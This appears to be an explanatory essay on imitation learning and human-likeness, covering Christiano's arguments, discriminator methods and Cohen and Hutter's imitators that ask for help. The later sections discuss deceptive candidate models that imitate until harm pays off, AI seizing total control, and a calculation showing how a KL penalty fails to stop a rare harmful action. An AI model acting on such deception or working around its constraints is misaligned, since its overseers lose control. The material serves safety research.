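A developer who uses examples has to choose whose to use and from what period. A policy trained on pooled driving logs from Boston and Singapore, without city labels, would learn to keep left some of the time in both. The Pew survey dates from 2019, but the models were trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025, and Grief-Albert and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model simulates the opinions of one era or a blend of several.

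Whether a model should copy human errors depends on its use. Simulated drivers should be distracted as often as real ones, and a chess partner for beginners should blunder, but a teammate in a cooperative game probably should not make mistakes on purpose. Recordings do not come with labels for which actions were mistakes, though comparisons can help to find faulty recordings, as they did in animation.

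The right action is harder to define in situations that no one has recorded. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Paul Christiano suggests defining it as what the person would do if they operated the system by remote control. The system has to predict that action from its own sensor readings. The simulated hand was recorded under remote control, and its movements were jerkier than normal. The definition also doesn't determine the right action until somebody operates the system.

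### Excluding what people never do

A weaker definition of human-likeness avoids some of these choices. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano considers an agent that should play a video game as well as possible "without doing anything a human wouldn't". Such an agent only has to stay within the range of things people do, without matching how often they do each one.

Developers can rule out some behavior from general knowledge instead of recordings. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* bases human-likeness on biological constraints, psychological and economic insights, and social consensus. One biological constraint is that nobody reacts to a threat in a hundredth of a second, so a developer can write a rule against reactions that fast.

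A driver who always goes left at the fork meets this definition, but one who drives onto the grass does not. A fixed score can express the definition by heavily penalizing everything outside the human range, so comparisons may be enough.

The definition has two weaknesses. Recordings cannot prove that people never do something. If none of 1,000 recorded drivers reversed through a junction, the true share of drivers who do so could still be 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would include no such driver about 5% of the time. The definition also applies to single behaviors, so it can accept a policy that no group of people resembles. If a thousand simulated drivers all turn left, each does something normal, but a thousand real drivers would not all turn left.

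In Christiano's example, people sometimes collect a star in the game but the agent cannot learn to. The discriminator may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human, and the agent may waste time chasing stars when it could have matched people's scores. Christiano's remedy is for the human player to stop collecting stars, so that the discriminator has to find another difference between the human and the agent.

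### Imitation as a safety strategy

Some researchers have proposed imitation as a way to make powerful AI systems safe. *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. The copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not plot to seize power unless its user would. Christiano answers the objection that people are not good enough at many tasks by saying that the system could imitate a person who is already working with AI help.

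His main objection is that a system may be unable to copy the person exactly. Suppose that a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks only if it takes 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The KL penalty from the fork example, with the person as the reference, gives

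always fail: ln(1/0.05) = 3.0

ever stack slowly: infinite, because the person never does

The best imitation is therefore to fail every time. The user wants slow, successful stacking, but people never stack that way, so an objective that rules out whatever people never do would rule out the useful behavior too. Christiano concludes that imitation offers no real guarantee and that the sensible fallback is to maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behavior.

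*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, proposes that the person should make the task easier to copy. A discriminator tries to tell the person from the system. The system tries to pass as the person, and the person tries to pass as the system while always completing the task. If the task is stacking blocks, the person would learn to stack slowly so that the robot could copy them. The method works only for tasks that both can do in ways the discriminator cannot tell apart. It fails if the person can only walk and the system can only crawl, although both can move.

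Cohen, Hutter and Nanda approached the problem from the side of uncertainty. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), their imitator keeps many candidate models of the person and weighs them by how well they explain the person's past actions. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates gives, and it asks the person to act with whatever probability is left over. Suppose there are two candidates at the fork:

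| | Left | Right | Grass | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Candidate B | 60% | 35% | 5% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

The imitator never chooses the grass, because one leading candidate rules it out. The paper proves that the imitator's requests to the person become rare over time. It also proves a limit on how likely an event can be under the imitator if it would have been unlikely with the person in charge. The proof assumes that one of the candidates is correct.

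In a toy example with about 530,000 candidates, the imitator recommended restaurants to clients who would quit if the mix of recommendations was wrong. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs.

Cohen's 2021 announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, drew replies about its efficiency and relevance. Christiano worried about candidates that imitate perfectly until a harmful action would be to their advantage. If such candidates are much simpler to specify than the honest one, the imitator might have to ask for help impossibly many times. Cohen answered that most wrong candidates would make ordinary mistakes early and be ruled out, and that a deceptive candidate is unlikely to be simpler than the honest one because it must also contain an accurate model of the person.

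Evan Hubinger objected that the paper assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah explained that its method does select among candidates that could be deceptive. Hubinger still doubted that the result would carry over to neural networks. Practical training produces one network instead of a weighted collection, and networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they might not disagree when they are wrong. Vanessa Kosoy thought that training several networks from different random starting points could approximate the required collection.

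Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a broader case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so and then let people die out would be a very poor imitation of any human. They answer six counterarguments, one of which is that part of a network might have its own goals, imitate well during training and act on those goals later. They reply that such a part would contribute nothing to training except approval of the imitation, and that training would tend to replace it with something simpler.

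Their argument assumes that the system imitates well, which *Against mimicry* denies for most realistic systems. The argument also relies on nobody having had the chance to take total control, so there are no recordings of what people would do with that chance.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents held near a predictive model by a KL penalty, and argues that this does not reliably control an advanced agent. If the predictive model gives a harmful action a probability of one in a million, always taking that action produces a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000) = 13.8. With a penalty strength of 0.1, this subtracts 1.38 from the reward, so a gain of 1.4 is enough to make the action worthwhile, even if the trusted person would never take it. The paper suggests a stricter rule, "don't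 do anything I *mightn't* do", which builds on the imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.
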